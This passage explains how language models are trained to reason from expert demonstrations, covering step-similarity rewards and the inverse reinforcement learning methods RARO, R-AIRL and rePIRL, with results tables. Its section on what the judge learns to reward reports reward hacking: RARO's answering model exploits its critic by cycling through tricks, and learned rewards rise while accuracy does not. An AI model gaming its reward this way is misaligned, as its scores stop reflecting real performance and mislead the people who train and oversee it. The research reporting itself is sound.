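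Despite this weakness, the method worked better than imitation. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard problems with solutions written by DeepSeek R1, then averaged its scores across four sets of competition-level problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on R1's reasoning traces | 16.6 |
| SFT on R1's final solutions | 16.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with answer checks | 24.5 |
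| Similarity reward for whole solutions | 25.9 |
| Similarity reward for each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity reward for each step, then answer checks | 28.3 |

SFT lowered the average by about eight points whether or not the training text included R1's search, so the missing search can't explain the drop here. The gain from the step reward was only three points, and it depended on discarding exercises in which all the model's attempts earned similar rewards. Without this filter, the average was 24.7.

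The gain was larger in software engineering, where Deng and colleagues used 5,000 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing programs and rewarded only the commands. When told which files to edit, the trained model fixed 14.8% of real software problems, up from 5.8% before training. SWE-Gym-7B, which an earlier project had fine-tuned from the same starting model, fixed 8.4%. The two projects used different demonstrations, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

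This approach relaxes the near-optimality assumption for the thinking between steps, where the model can reason in any way, but keeps it for the steps themselves. A player who solves the Countdown puzzle by starting with 10 − 3 = 7 would get little reward, even though that route also reaches 38. Every exercise starts from the expert's correct steps, so the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs solutions that divide cleanly into steps and a model good enough to write sensible steps.

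### Inferring a reward from the expert's answers

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the goal or reward that a demonstrator was pursuing from the demonstrator's behaviour. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, apply it to tasks where people have plenty of good answers but no program to check new ones. They start from a version of the noisily rational model:

p(a | q) = p₀(a | q) · exp(r(a, q)/λ) / Z(q)

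Here q is the question, a is the answer, p₀ is the original model's probability, r is the unknown reward, λ sets how strongly the reward affects the choice, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To make the expert's answers as probable as possible, one adjusts r in the direction

(1/λ) · ( E_expert[∇r] − E_model[∇r] )

where E is an average and ∇r is the change to the reward's parameters that would increase r. In words, raise the reward for the expert's answers and lower it for the model's. The model then trains to earn more of the new reward, and the cycle repeats until the two kinds of answer look alike.

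Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), has one language model play both sides:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer. It does this 16 times.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, reads the question with one of these answers and the expert's answer. It reasons about them, then names the expert's answer or declares a tie.
3. In the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for naming the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. The answering model earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.
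4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles together. Half the critic's practice pairs come from a store of earlier answers.

The critic never sees the answering model's reasoning, so RARO applies the noisily rational model only to finished answers. This avoids a problem with fitting that model to edited records, which omit the expert's checks and so make the expert seem to dislike checking. It also means that RARO learns nothing about the expert's search.

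In one test, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters tried one combination after another and noted whether each was too high or too low, which the fine-tuned model didn't do. This search was clumsy. In one printed attempt with 19, 11, 48 and 6, the model repeated two combinations within its first 13 and labelled 50 "too low", but it found 48 ÷ (19 − (11 + 6)) on the twentieth.

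So a model can learn to search from demonstrations that contain no search, provided it can make its own attempts and something rewards the good ones. The benefit depended on how many tokens the model could write. With 256 tokens, RARO's model solved 33.1% of the puzzles, fewer than SFT's 40.7%. With 2,048 tokens it solved 54.4%, and with 4,096, 61.3%.

### Inferring a reward for each step

Two other methods learn to score every token of a reasoning trace. R-AIRL, from Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has the objective

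max over φ, min over θ: E_expert[R_φ(y)] − E_model[R_φ(y)]

where y is a trace, R_φ averages the token rewards, φ stands for the reward's parameters and θ for the reasoning model's. The reward model widens the gap between the expert's traces and the reasoning model's, and the reasoning model closes it by earning more reward. The two take turns.

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop with expert traces by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it lowers the reward for the model's attempts, it weights each attempt by exp(r)/p, where r is the attempt's current reward and p is the probability that the model writes it. Attempts with a high reward and a low probability therefore count most. The table compares the percentage of problems solved by each of the three methods, by SFT and by ordinary reinforcement learning.

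| Method | Model and test | SFT | Inferred reward | Answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Qwen2.5-1.5B, making 24 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| R-AIRL | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| R-AIRL | Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| rePIRL | Qwen3-4B, five mathematics tests | 25.7 | 41.6 (with answer checks) | 38.4 |

SFT is a weak baseline in some of these rows. On DeepMath, a collection of varied mathematics problems, the demonstrations were final answers without working, and SFT left the model slightly below its original 44.2%. Another verifier-free method, which rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable, reached 49.3%. On GSM8K, the demonstrations were the human solutions that had lowered accuracy in Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, so R-AIRL may lead partly because SFT harmed the model.

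R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and test, but only when Fanconi and colleagues picked the best of three reward densities for each. The best version usually scored only the last token. Scoring every token was much less stable and left Qwen2.5-7B at 38.4% on GSM8K. R-AIRL and SFT both stayed below 5% on AIME problems.

The main rePIRL results come from training on both the inferred reward and answer checks, with the answer checks weighted at least ten times as heavily. Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the inferred reward alone and report a gain of 13.6% on MATH problems over the original model.

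### What the judge learns to reward

A judge that learns to separate expert work from a model's may rely on any difference between them, including style. Fanconi and colleagues observed this when they treated all expert traces as good and all the model's traces as bad. The judge's reward correlated weakly with correctness, at 0.18, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 31% of GSM8K problems.

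They counted the model's trace as good if its final answer agreed with the expert's. This change alone raised accuracy to 56%. They also added expert traces with deliberate errors as bad examples. With both changes, the correlation with correctness rose to 0.54, while the correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

Wu and colleagues also found training unstable and used much the same remedy, adding the model's correct attempts to the expert data and treating only its failures as bad. Both remedies reintroduce information about which answers are correct. Comparing an answer with the expert's is very close to checking it against an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no external verifier. Rewarding correct answers directly did better than R-AIRL in all nine of their comparisons.

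The resulting step rewards respond to some errors. When Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operation in a correct GSM8K solution, the sharpest drop in reward came within seven tokens of the change in up to 86% of cases, about 30 points above chance. However, they had trained the reward model on the same kinds of change, so it may be less sensitive to a flawed argument with correct arithmetic. They also report that the learned reward sometimes kept rising while accuracy didn't, particularly when every token had a score.

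A step-reward model could also learn to penalise phrases such as "go back" if the expert traces were polished, because those phrases would appear only in the model's attempts. Counting the model's correct attempts as good should reduce this risk, since some of them will include backtracking. Fanconi and colleagues measured how the reward correlated with correctness and formatting, but did not measure its correlation with backtracking.

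In RARO, the answering model learned to exploit the critic by cycling through a set of tricks as the critic lost the ability to detect earlier ones. Cai and colleagues used the store of old answers to counter this. Without the store, the critic's performance swung widely after about 300 steps, until the critic rated every pair a tie and learning stopped. The smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

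The repaired critic declared a tie in about 70% of its comparisons, although that model solved only 41% of the test problems, so many ties probably rewarded wrong answers. But the critic had learned something about correctness. When it chose among 16 answers by the largest model, without seeing the expert's, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Cai and colleagues also trained models to write poems, with published human poems as the expert answers. RARO is meant for tasks like this, where no program can check the answer. GPT-5 preferred the largest model's poem to the human one in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% after SFT. But the rewards oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable account of what the critic preferred. GPT-5 is also a language model with its own preferences, so its verdict can't rule out that the poems mainly improved in polish.

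RARO relaxes the assumption that the expert's method is near-optimal, but it still depends heavily on the expert's answer being near-optimal. If that answer is wrong, the model can earn more reward by repeating the mistake than by correcting it. An answer better than the expert's can also earn less reward, because the critic is rewarded for recognising the expert's answer. For example, if the critic can tell a better poem from the human one, it learns to score the better poem lower.
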